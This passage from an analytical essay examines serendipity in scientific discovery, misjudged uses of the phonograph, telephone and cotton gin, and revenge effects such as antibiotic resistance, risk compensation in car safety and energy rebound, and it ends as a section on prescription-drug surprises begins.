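*Serendipity* means finding something valuable without looking for it. The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word in 1754, from a tale about three princes of Serendip who kept finding things "which they were not in quest of". Robert Merton brought the word into sociology and collected examples for decades.

For *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) spent six months in Merton's archive and gathered 118 examples. Yaqub kept 110 of them and sorted them by whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem and by which problem the discovery solved.

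| Type | Looking for something in particular? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat, then accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Investigators of a wartime mustard gas leak found that the soldiers' white blood cells had dropped, which led to chemotherapy for cancer |
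| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | Constantin Fahlberg, doing general research on sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask with a dried film inside that held the broken glass together, and later used the idea for safety glass in cars |

Yaqub warns that how a discovery is classified can depend on the period a historian looks at. Goodyear's accident seems undirected to a historian who considers only the moment at the stove. Penicillin is Walpolian if the period is limited to 1928, when Fleming was studying the appearance of staphylococci and killing them was a different problem. But he had treated infected wounds in the First World War and had looked for safer antiseptics ever since, so over the full fifteen years the discovery looks Mertonian.

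The number of accidents is just as open to interpretation. Yaqub counts eight between the first use of quinine and the mass production of penicillin, including Hunt's cantaloupe and a synthetic dye found by a chemist who was trying to make quinine. Another historian could treat the whole sequence as one discovery, or as a century of planned chemistry with some luck.

Yaqub also describes four ways serendipity comes about, and thinks each is necessary to some degree. A theory makes an odd result stand out, an observer has the skill or equipment to see it, an error produces it, or a network of people carries it to someone who can use it. All four contributed to penicillin, from the contaminated plate to Chain's reading. If Yaqub is right, laboratories can make lucky discoveries more or less likely. For example, very tidy procedures may remove the errors that some discoveries depend on.

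Merton's files are good evidence of the forms serendipity takes, but not of how common it is. He suspected that many of the anecdotes were exaggerated or invented, and Yaqub required only that the stories be plausible. The evidence is biased in both directions. Scientific papers usually leave out the wrong turns, and some scientists play down luck because it seems to diminish their achievement. Others claim afterwards to have had a hunch, which nobody can check.

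### Estimates of how often it happens

Krauss (2026) made the broadest count in *Predictable serendipity*, examining more than 750 major discoveries and finding a report of a serendipitous moment in about one in six. *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post on the study, describes the sample as all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize from 1901 to 2022, plus others from textbooks and lists of the greatest scientists.

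Krauss argues that even these discoveries depended more on new tools than on chance. Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays while experimenting with a discharge tube, and an improved microscope revealed cells. The discoveries tended to come soon after the tool, and other researchers could have made them with the same equipment. On this account, X-rays were an unanticipated benefit of introducing the discharge tube.

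The argument fits some cases better than others. By 1928, bacteriologists had been growing colonies on plates like Fleming's for about forty years, so no new tool explains why he found penicillin then. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* also questions whether every discovery was "in the air", and gives more weight to the individual scientist and the circumstances. Even where Krauss is right, a new instrument may make a discovery likely without indicating what it will be.

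A narrower study, Schindler's *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025), produced a much higher figure for the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024. Of the 71 awards, counting shared prizes separately where they honoured different work, 33 were for finding a new kind of thing or a new property of one. In 19 of these, scientists observed the thing before they could explain it. In the other 14, a theory had predicted it, as with the Higgs boson. In its own documents, the Nobel Foundation described all 19 in the first group as surprising, but only one of the 14. A second person coded the texts independently, and the results agreed closely.

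Part of the gap between 19 in 33 and one in six comes from what the two researchers left out. Schindler excluded awards for instruments and general theory. With those included, the 19 surprises make up 27 per cent of the 71 awards, which is a minimum because Schindler did not check the excluded work for surprises. The two researchers also counted different things. A result can be surprising even when the experiment was deliberate. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz were searching for objects orbiting other stars when they found the first planet around a sun-like star in 1995. It was the size of Jupiter and so close to its star that many astronomers at first doubted it was a planet. Schindler counts the discovery as a surprise, although nothing had gone wrong and nobody had been looking for something else.

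The share of drug discoveries that were unplanned depends heavily on the period. López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025), in *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, sorted 20 newer antidepressants into four patterns, from purely serendipitous to not serendipitous at all. Eighteen involved no serendipity, and the other two, moclobemide and ketamine, were mixed. Chemists made moclobemide to lower blood fats, then developed it as an antidepressant after finding in rats that it blocked an enzyme already linked to depression. Ketamine was developed as an anaesthetic, and its effect on mood came to light partly among people who took it illegally.

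The same group had found earlier that serendipity played a part in most of the psychiatric drugs of the 1950s. They cite an estimate by other researchers that it helped in developing 24 per cent of all drugs on the market. These results are consistent because the accidents of the 1950s made the later planning possible. Doctors were testing imipramine for schizophrenia when they noticed that it relieved depression. Pharmacologists then worked out that it kept the brain chemical serotonin active for longer, and companies set out to make drugs that did only that, including fluoxetine (Prozac). A study's result therefore depends on whether it starts with imipramine, an accidental discovery, or fluoxetine, a planned one. López-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the discoverers' own papers and memoirs.

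The largest study, *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024), measured how often research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ends up somewhere other than its stated target. It did not examine discoveries. The NIH labels each grant with the diseases and topics it covers. The researchers trained a program on these grants and used it to label the resulting papers, which gave them about 1.25 million paper-grant pairs covering 90,962 grants. They counted a category as "unexpected" if the paper had it and the grant did not.

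By this measure, 70 per cent of papers had at least one unexpected category. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and when the researchers merged similar ones, the figure fell to 58 per cent. On average, 33 per cent of a paper's merged categories were unexpected. Allowing for mistakes by the program lowered these figures to 55 and 30 per cent.

But a paper can count as unexpected under this measure without being surprising. If a diabetes grant leads to a paper that is also about kidney disease, the paper counts, although anyone who studies diabetes expects to deal with kidneys. Aslan and colleagues say that a category they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators. After merging, only 11 per cent of papers had no category in common with their grant. Grants with more labels also produced fewer unexpected categories, as would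 happen if part of the effect came from how fully officials described the grant.

An unexpected category also does not mean that the work was valuable. A paper reporting that a diabetes drug damages the liver would count in the same way as one reporting that it cures a liver disease. Citations are the closest thing in the study to a test of value, and the results hardly changed when the researchers looked only at the most cited papers.

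### Good by definition

None of these figures shows whether surprises are mostly good. Yaqub defines serendipity as making discoveries that are both unexpected and beneficial, and *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity* (2022) notes that writers consistently use the word for positive events. Under this usage, the discovery would not have been called serendipity if Fleming's mould had fatally poisoned a laboratory assistant.

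Some of the studies do not require a benefit in their definition, but their samples still favor beneficial discoveries. López-Muñoz and colleagues define serendipity as finding something unexpected, but they looked only at drugs that doctors prescribe. A sample of Nobel-winning discoveries also favors benefits, because Alfred Nobel's will reserved the prizes for people who had conferred "the greatest benefit to mankind". Prize committees do not always meet that standard, and a discovery can do both good and harm. Otto Hahn received a Nobel Prize for nuclear fission, which he and Fritz Strassmann had found in 1938 while checking whether uranium produced radium. Less than seven years after the discovery, the United States dropped two fission bombs on Japan.

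These studies measure what share of major advances were surprises. Finding out how surprises lean requires the share of surprises that were advances:

share of surprises that were good = good surprises ÷ (good surprises + bad surprises)

About 125 of Krauss's 750 discoveries, or one in six, were good surprises. If the same research and its products had also caused 25 bad surprises of similar importance, five in six surprises would have been good. If they had caused 625, only one in six would have been good. Krauss's figure would be the same in both cases because the sample doesn't include harms.

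The European Environment Agency's case studies have the opposite fault because they include only hazards. Combining the two collections would not help, because the proportion of harms to benefits would depend on how many cases each collection's compilers chose to include. Estimating that proportion requires choosing the technologies first, without regard to how they turned out, and then looking equally hard for unexpected harms and benefits.

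## What inventors expected of the phonograph, the telephone and the cotton gin

Inventors have often built the device they intended but misjudged how people would use it. The phonograph, the telephone and the cotton gin are the usual examples. Popular accounts exaggerate the misjudgment in all three cases, and documents from the time show smaller, more specific mistakes.

### Edison's list of uses

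In 1877 Thomas Edison built the phonograph, which recorded sound as dents in a sheet of tinfoil and could play it back. In the popular version of the story, which Jared Diamond gives in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Edison proposed ten uses for the phonograph, ranked music low among them, and took about twenty years to concede that music was the main one.

The list comes from Edison's 1878 magazine article, *The Phonograph and Its Future*. Edison did write that the machine's "main utility" was letter-writing and other dictation, and he designed the standard model for that purpose. A businessman would speak his letter onto a sheet of foil and post it, saving the cost of a clerk. But Edison also gave music its own heading and predicted that people would use the phonograph liberally for it, though he underestimated the size of that market. He imagined a friend singing into the machine on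 a morning visit so that the host could play the song to guests in the evening.

| Use Edison predicted in 1878 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dictating letters | Offices sent many early machines back, but dictation machines later sold steadily for decades |
| Music | Became the main business in the 1890s |
| Books read aloud, for blind people among others | American libraries began lending them to blind readers in 1934, and a mass market came much later |
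| Talking dolls, in time for Christmas 1878 | Edison sold some in 1890 and withdrew them within weeks |
| Recording telephone calls | Answering machines became common about a century later |

Over the next two decades, customers determined which uses of the phonograph mattered most. Edison had claimed that a recording would last for 50 to 100 plays, but the foil tore easily and the sound soon faded. He turned to electric lighting, and rivals replaced the foil with wax. He then brought out his own wax machine, and in June 1888 he declared in *The Perfected Phonograph* that his predictions of ten years earlier had come true.

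The businessman Jesse Lippincott bought the rights to market the machines that year and leased them to offices through a network of regional companies. The machines were hard to keep working, and stenographers disliked them. In November 1889 Louis Glass, who ran the regional company in San Francisco, put a coin-operated phonograph in a saloon, where it took in about $1,000 in less than six months. Other companies copied him. An 1892 issue of their trade journal, The Phonogram, lists band, banjo and vocal records for sale and includes an article on dictation, so for a time the companies pursued both entertainment and office use. Lippincott's company went bankrupt in 1894, and Edison began selling cheaper machines to households.

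Some musicians thought the new use was harmful. The bandleader John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that people would stop learning to play and sing if machines made music for them.

### Who forecast the telephone correctly

In his 1878 article, Edison also wrote that because telephone calls left no record, people could use the telephone only for "simple conversational chit-chat" and unimportant business. He proposed attaching a phonograph to record the calls. Telephone companies later made a great deal of money from social calls.

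Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students collected forecasts about the telephone from 1876 to the Second World War and asked which had come true and why. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) later built on Pool's work to study predictions about the internet.

The best forecast in Pool's collection came from Alexander Graham Bell, the telephone's inventor. In March 1878 he described a telephone system in a letter to the organisers of a new company in Britain. Wires from homes, shops and factories would meet at a central office, which could connect any two of them, and other wires would join the cities. At the time, most telephones came in pairs linked by a private wire, and the first commercial exchange was two months old.

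Journalists and reformers wrongly predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, which neither its developers nor police experts had suggested. In 1879 William Preece of the British Post Office told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. This was a reasonable point about the price of labour, though people now quote it as a joke, and Britain did adopt the telephone slowly. But the Post Office also ran the telegraphs and had reason to hold back a competitor, so the forecast may have contributed to the slow adoption.

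The most famous misjudgement is less well documented. Western Union, the American telegraph company, supposedly refused to buy Bell's patent for $100,000, and its president, William Orton, supposedly asked what use the company could make of an "electrical toy". American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* gives the remark only as hearsay. If Orton did misjudge the telephone, he soon changed his mind. Western Union entered the telephone business within about a year and left it in 1879 under a settlement in which Bell's company agreed to stay out of telegraphy.

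Pool concluded that the accurate forecasters had considered the technology and the market together. Bell and his partners had to persuade investors, so they had to work out what they could build, what it would cost and who would pay. Journalists only had to imagine what the device might do. Pool also found few useful forecasts from historians and social scientists. One difficulty was that the telephone could both increase and reduce the same activity. It let patients summon a doctor more easily, but it also let the doctor give advice without a visit.

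Pool's explanation deserves caution for two reasons. Bell's circle, unlike journalists, had the power to make their forecasts come true. Lippincott also combined a working machine with a business plan, yet he chose the wrong customers. Anyone who looks back from a successful industry will tend to find founders with good foresight.

The telephone's founders did not expect people to use it for casual conversation. Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, a study of American telephone advertising, traces this mistake to the telegraph. Promoters saw the telephone as the telegraph's descendant and assumed that people would also use it for short practical messages. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a telephone manager surveyed calls in 1909 and found that 30 per cent were "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average, which he wanted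 to reduce. This made some commercial sense, because many households paid a flat rate and shared a line with their neighbours. A long chat brought in no extra money and kept others off the line.

By the 1920s the companies were advertising the telephone as a way to chat with friends and family. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*, Fischer credits a change of staff at AT&T, the company that grew out of Bell's. People from marketing and journalism replaced managers from the telegraph business, and one of the newcomers compared the old policy to carmakers telling customers not to drive on Sundays. Fischer says the companies had always known that customers used the telephone to gossip. They had failed to see the value of those calls, and more forecasting would not necessarily have corrected that.

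### Whitney's gin

A cotton gin separates cotton fibre from the seeds. Roller gins, which had existed for many centuries, squeeze the fibre between two rollers that are too close together for the seeds to pass. In 1793 Eli Whitney, a young Yale graduate staying on a Georgia plantation, designed a gin in which wire teeth on a turning cylinder dragged the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds, and a rotating brush cleared the teeth. It suited short-staple cotton, which grows across much of the American South but has fuzzy seeds that cling to the fibre. Long-staple cotton is easier to clean but grew only near the coast.

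Whitney's letter to his father of 11 September 1793 does not support the popular story that he hoped the cotton gin would reduce the need for slave labour and was dismayed when slavery expanded instead. He wrote that several gentlemen had said a better gin would be a great thing for the country and for its inventor, that the plantation's manager, Phineas Miller, had offered to pay for the experiments and share the profits, and that he himself would not give up his rights for ten thousand dollars. He did not mention slavery. One letter is not a full record of his views, but he and Miller planned to clean planters' cotton in return for a share of it, so they stood to gain from a larger crop.

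Whitney told his father that one man could clean ten times as much cotton with the new gin as by any earlier method, and that a man and a horse could do more than fifty men "with the old machines". His mention of old machines is hard to reconcile with the common account, repeated in the Digital Public Library of America's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery*, that workers had to remove the seeds by hand. Whitney also wrote that the gin would save this labour "without throwing any class of People out of business". He was right, though probably for a reason he did not consider. Cheap cleaning made it profitable to plant short-staple cotton far inland, and because nobody had a machine to pick it, the gin created many times more work in the fields than it saved in cleaning.

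American cotton output rose 400-fold, from about five million pounds in 1793 to two billion in 1860, according to HistoryCentral's *1793 Cotton Gin Invented*. The number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to 1.5 million in 1820 and nearly four million in 1860.

Census figures alone do not show that the cotton gin caused the enslaved population to grow, although popular accounts often present the growth as its result. That population grew by between 23 and 33 per cent in every decade from 1790 to 1860, mostly because births exceeded deaths, and Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808. Cotton's clearest effect was on where enslaved people lived and what owners stood to lose. Owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older slave states to the cotton frontier, often separating families, and the rising price of a field hand gave slaveholders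 much more reason to resist abolition. Without cotton, slavery might have ended earlier and more peacefully, but nobody can quantify that.

Historians also disagree about how much of the cotton boom to credit to Whitney. In Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, Ariel Ron argues that demand from Britain's mechanised textile mills mattered far more than any method of ginning. The legend of Whitney as the South's saviour largely began as a legal argument that Miller made during a patent suit and the judge repeated. Joseph Eve had designed a self-feeding roller gin in 1788, and planters used improved roller gins into the 1820s and later, partly because Whitney's gin tore the fibres. Ron also notes that the United States was already Britain's largest cotton supplier by 1802, and argues that this was too early for the new gin to have had much effect. This argument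 is weaker, because gin makers copied Whitney's design so fast that he spent years suing them.

Other changes besides the cotton gin contributed to the growth of cotton production. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the amount of cotton a worker picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, which they attribute mainly to better varieties of cotton. The historian Edward Baptist attributes the rise to systematic violence against the pickers. The US government also forced Native American nations off the land that became the centre of cotton growing.

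These causes multiplied one another, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the outcome. Without Whitney, another maker would probably have built a fast gin within a few years, since a rival patented one with circular saws in 1796. Without any fast way to clean short-staple cotton, the inland boom would have been much smaller, however strong the demand from British mills.

### Why uses are hard to foresee

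In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Rosenberg argued, for several reasons, that most of the uncertainty about an invention remains after people know that it works.

New technologies usually perform poorly at first. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, so it was reasonable in the late 1940s to think that the world needed only a few computers. People who thought so failed to foresee how much computers would improve. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

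An invention's usefulness may also depend on others that do not yet exist. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications. Light became useful for communications once engineers had glass fibre good enough to carry it. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

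People tend to think of a new technology as a substitute for an old one or a supplement to it. Americans in the 1830s saw railways as feeders for the canals, and Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to serve places that telegraph wires could not reach, such as ships. Edison similarly thought of the phonograph as a replacement for the stenographer.

People used the cotton gin as Whitney intended, so Rosenberg's point about missing inventions explains its consequences better than the idea that he misjudged its use. Cleaning was only one step in producing cotton, and the complementary invention, a mechanical picker, did not come into wide use until the 1940s. Planters used enslaved workers to pick the cotton.

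Rosenberg acknowledged that his evidence was anecdotal and that he had deliberately chosen important innovations. That choice makes underestimation look more common than it is, because it leaves out the many inventions whose promoters expected too much. He also judges some predictions harshly. In 1915 J. J. Carty, a telephone engineer, predicted that wireless telephones would mainly serve places that wires could not reach, which was roughly true for the next sixty years.

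### What follows from a misjudged use

Rosenberg preferred the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" for many of these cases, because the people making decisions had no useful probabilities. If the uses of a technology are unknown, so are most of its effects, and the range of possible outcomes is wider than its makers' plans suggest. Recorded music and telephone conversation were mostly welcome surprises, while the growth of cotton slavery was a catastrophe. Three famous examples cannot show whether unexpected benefits or harms are more common.

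Suppose an unforeseen use is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, so its average effect is zero. If the people it affects can reject a harmful use without loss, the average is a gain of 5, because they gain 10 half the time and lose nothing otherwise. Phonograph and telephone customers were roughly in this position, since they chose the new uses themselves and could stop paying for them. People don't have this protection when somebody else chooses the use and profits from it.

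Rosenberg's practical advice has the same limit. According to Stanford News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*, he doubted that governments or investors could reliably pick winners, and saw this as one reason venture capitalists spread their money over many projects. Investors who do this can lose only what they put into each project. The planters who invested in cotton chose how to use the gin, but the enslaved people who picked the crop bore most of the harm and could not refuse it.

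## Antibiotics, safer cars and efficient engines: when a technology works against its purpose

Leaded petrol stopped engine knock, CFCs kept food cold and Whitney's gin cleaned cotton, but all three caused damage elsewhere. Other technologies undermine the purpose people adopted them for. The historian Edward Tenner called this a *revenge effect* in *Why Things Bite Back* (1996).

Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge*, an article about the book, separates revenge effects from side effects and trade-offs. A side effect is a drawback that comes with a benefit, and a trade-off gives up one good thing for another, as when safety equipment makes flights more expensive. A rule requiring parents to buy a separate seat for each baby would have a revenge effect if many families drove instead of flying. Driving is more dangerous, so a rule meant to protect children could kill more of them.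 Publishers Weekly's *Why Things Bite Back* gives the milder example of air conditioning on underground trains, which can heat the platforms by as much as 10°F (5.5°C).

According to Farnam Street, the technology need only reverse the benefit for a small subset of its users. This is a low bar. Smoke alarms cause a few cancers and prevent many more deaths, and few people would say that they have failed. It is more informative to ask how much of the intended gain disappears:

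share lost = (expected gain − actual gain) ÷ expected gain

The expected gain is what the technology would achieve if people or bacteria behaved as before. If 100 per cent of that gain is lost, the technology achieves nothing, and a larger loss makes the original problem worse.

### Antibiotics and resistance

A few of the billions of bacteria in an infected patient may carry a gene that protects them from a drug. Our World in Data's *Antibiotics and Antibiotic Resistance* describes enzymes that break down penicillin and its relatives, and proteins that pump another drug, tetracycline, out of the cell. These defences use energy, so resistant bacteria tend to grow more slowly when the drug is absent. Once the patient takes the drug, the resistant bacteria multiply as their competitors die. They can also pass the genes to other species of bacteria.

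Even correct use of antibiotics promotes resistance, because a pill taken for a sore throat also reaches the bacteria that live harmlessly in the gut and nose. Some of these bacteria can cause serious disease later.

Alexander Fleming ended his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), with a warning about resistance. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little, so that the surviving streptococci become resistant. Mr X infects his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. Fleming concluded that anyone who uses penicillin should use enough. Penicillin still works against the streptococcus that causes most bacterial sore throats, but Fleming was right about other bacteria. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcal infections that resisted penicillin rose from about one in seven in 1946 to more than half in 1948.

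Warnings about antibiotic resistance went unheeded. *The future of antibiotics* (Spellberg, 2014) quotes a Nobel laureate who wrote in 1962 that infectious disease had almost ceased to matter to society. Drug companies later lost interest in antibiotics, partly because a drug that cures patients in a week earns less than one they take for life, and US approvals of new antibiotics fell by 90 per cent over thirty years. Nearly nine in ten countries now have a national plan against resistance, but only 42 fund, carry out and monitor theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

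The latest global estimate, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistance, meaning deaths that would not have happened if the drugs had worked on every infection. Another 3.57 million people died with a resistant infection but would probably have died even if it had been treatable, which brings the total to the often-quoted 4.71 million. Much of this estimate comes from statistical models that fill in for countries without data, and it may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) reports on a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries and found that resistance caused a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than modelling had indicated.

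Antibiotics could have prevented the 1.14 million deaths but did not. Calculating what share of their potential benefit has been lost also requires the number of deaths that antibiotics still prevent, which nobody has counted reliably.

| Deaths antibiotics still prevent each year | Share of the possible gain lost to resistance |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 36% |
| 5 million | 19% |
| 10 million | 10% |

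The top row is probably too pessimistic. Our World in Data cites an estimate that the sulfa drugs, which reached American patients in 1937, cut deaths from all causes by 3 per cent. The same proportion of the roughly 68 million deaths worldwide in 2021 would be about 2 million, and doctors now have many better drugs. For the bottom row, *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development* gives a starting point. Infections that were probably bacterial caused about a third of American and British deaths in 1901 and about 5 per cent in 1990. If half of that fall was due to antibiotics, and the rest to sanitation, vaccines and better living conditions, antibiotics would prevent about 10 million deaths a year at today's number of deaths. So resistance has probably cancelled only between a tenth and a third of the gain.

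Resistance could hardly cancel much more than 100 per cent of the benefit of antibiotics. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes that in 1941, just before penicillin, staphylococcal infections that reached the bloodstream killed 80 per cent of patients. Someone whose infection resists every drug is roughly back in the position of those patients, but no worse off. The main exception is that surgeons and cancer doctors now attempt treatments that would be too dangerous without working antibiotics.

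The cause of resistance is clearer than the remedy. Singer, Gleason and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared antibiotic use with resistance in 114 countries and estimated that using 10 per cent less would mean 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, about 3 per cent of the total. Comparisons between countries cannot prove cause and effect, and few of the samples came from poor countries, where most of the deaths occur. In several African trials, giving young children an antibiotic once or twice a year cut their death rate by around 15 per cent, so too little treatment is still the larger problem in some places.

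### Safer cars and riskier driving

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without these features. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that the rules had not reduced deaths. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down, so some of the added safety is lost to faster or more careless driving. Economists call this *risk compensation* or offsetting behaviour.

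Peltzman used data from before the rules to model how road deaths depended on factors such as income, speed and the number of young drivers, and projected the death rate that would have followed without regulation. The actual rate was no lower. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died, and there were more non-fatal accidents. On this estimate, about 100 per cent of the expected safety gain was lost. The abstract of his monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), more cautiously calls the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

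The result depends heavily on the projection, which nobody can check directly. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some offsetting, but much larger engineering gains. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found that the rules had clearly reduced deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting. *Peltzman Effect*, a post on the blog Angry Bear, objects that accident rates have fallen, but this is a weak argument because they were already falling before the rules.

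Seat-belt laws offer a better test, because American states passed them at different times. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared states before and after their laws and found that wearing belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers endangered other people. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government expected about 5,500. Careless driving does not seem to explain the gap. The official figure may have been too high, and the people who start wearing a belt because of a law may differ from those who do not.

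The evidence is worse for anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, tested whether more careless driving would cancel the benefit. They studied a Munich taxi company that had fitted the brakes to only some of its otherwise similar cars. The taxis had 747 accidents over three years, and those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been chance. Observers riding as ordinary passengers noted that drivers with anti-lock brakes cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

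In Munich, then, the share lost was about 100 per cent. An insignificant difference in collisions does not show that the brakes did harm, though AutoSpies, a car news site, concludes from this and similar evidence that they may do more harm than good. Nor does it show that careless driving was the only cause of the loss. The taxis with anti-lock brakes were over-represented mainly in accidents that were not their drivers' fault. This may be because a car that stops sooner is more likely to be hit by a following car that can't. In American crash records, cars with anti-lock brakes hit the car in front about a third less often on wet roads, but were hit from behind about 30 per cent more often.

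Later studies disagree about whether ordinary motorists behave like the taxi drivers. In a study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, researchers lent people six instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. They found no significant difference in speed, following distance or lane changes, though a month may be too short for habits to change. According to Purdue News, a study of drivers in Washington State over five years from 1992 found that riskier driving cancelled out the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes.

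Seat belts and anti-lock brakes may affect driving behavior differently because of what the driver notices. A belt makes no difference until there is a crash, while better brakes change how the car handles every day and allow people to drive faster in the rain.

### The rebound effect

A more efficient engine makes each kilometre cheaper, so people may drive further and use up part of the fuel they would have saved. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. Suppose a car covers 12 kilometres per litre and its owner drives 12,000 kilometres a year, which takes 1,000 litres. If a new engine raises efficiency by 20 per cent, to 14.4 kilometres per litre, and the owner drives 5 per cent more, the car uses 875 litres a year. Without the extra driving, it would use about 833.

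| | Distance (km) | Fuel (litres) | Saving (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 12,000 | 1,000 | – |
| New engine, same driving | 12,000 | 833 | 167 |
| New engine, 5% more driving | 12,600 | 875 | 125 |

The owner expected to save 167 litres but saved 125, so the rebound, the share of the expected saving that was lost, is 42 ÷ 167, or 25 per cent. In general, if efficiency rises by a fraction *e* and use by a fraction *u*, the expected saving is *e* ÷ (1 + *e*) of the original fuel and the actual saving is (*e* − *u*) ÷ (1 + *e*), so the rebound is *u* ÷ *e*. The technology backfires, using more fuel than before, only if use grows by a larger percentage than efficiency, which here would mean driving more than 20 per cent further.

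More efficient engines make driving cheaper, so people drive more, but studies mostly find that the extra driving uses less fuel than the engines save. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender studied American states from 1966 to 2001 and found that extra driving offset about 4.5 per cent of the fuel saving at first and 22 per cent in the long run. At the incomes of the late 1990s, the long-run figure fell to about 11 per cent, probably because richer people care less about the price of fuel.

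These figures leave out the energy used when people spend the money they save, for example on a flight, and the extra demand that follows when lower fuel use brings down the price of energy. Estimates that include these effects are higher, and they are less certain because they depend on models of a whole economy. In 2013 Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues put the maximum rebound at about 60 per cent. A 2021 review of 33 studies, led by Paul Brockway, concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. Most of these estimates imply that efficiency still saves energy, though much less than expected.

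The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that efficiency would increase the use of coal. He pointed out that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and that their total coal use then rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Railways and growing industry would have raised demand for iron anyway, so efficiency cannot explain all of the increase.

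A clear reversal did occur in Mexico, where from 2009 the government subsidised new refrigerators and air conditioners for 1.5 million households that handed in old ones. Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler found that the new refrigerators saved only about a quarter of the electricity that planners had predicted, and that households with new air conditioners used more electricity than before. Some of the refrigerator shortfall came from bad forecasting, because the new models were larger and the old ones less wasteful than planners had assumed. Households used their air conditioners more because cooling had become cheaper.

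Those families were also cooler. Rebound can be a failure when the goal is to save energy, but not when the goal is a comfortable home that a household can finally afford.

### Hirschman's objection

People have long used stories like these to argue against reform. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Albert Hirschman collected two centuries of arguments against the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state, and found the same few patterns in them. One, which he called the *perversity thesis*, is that an attempt to improve something makes it worse. Another, the *futility thesis*, is that the attempt changes nothing. Peltzman's claim about total deaths is a futility claim, and his claim about pedestrians is closer to perversity.

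Hirschman, who had earlier praised unforeseen difficulties for bringing out people's ingenuity, accepted that perverse effects happen. But he objected that writers assert them far more often than they demonstrate them, because the story of a proud reformer being humbled is so satisfying. Unwelcome effects often cancel only part of the gain, and people can notice them and adjust the policy.

The best-known story of a perverse effect supports him. In colonial Delhi, the British supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released their snakes when the payments stopped. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian group, looked for the source in 2025 and found no contemporary record of such breeding, only an 1873 newspaper report of a rumour.

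Hirschman's objection weakens any general expectation that interventions will backfire, including one based on Tenner's examples, since Tenner looked for cases that had backfired. It does not weaken a measured result. If an official in Mexico had dismissed a warning about air conditioners as a stock argument, the official would have been wrong, because electricity use rose.

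## Prescription drugs: surprises counted after approval

Prescription drugs allow a fairer count of surprises than collections of failures or prize-winning discoveries do, because a researcher can take every drug a regulator approved in certain years and look up what people later found out about each one.

Regulators keep the records needed to count these surprises. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works for a stated purpose, called an *indication*, and that the benefits outweigh the known risks. The label lists the purpose and the risks. Regulators also date later warnings, withdrawals and new indications, so a researcher can compare them with the original label.

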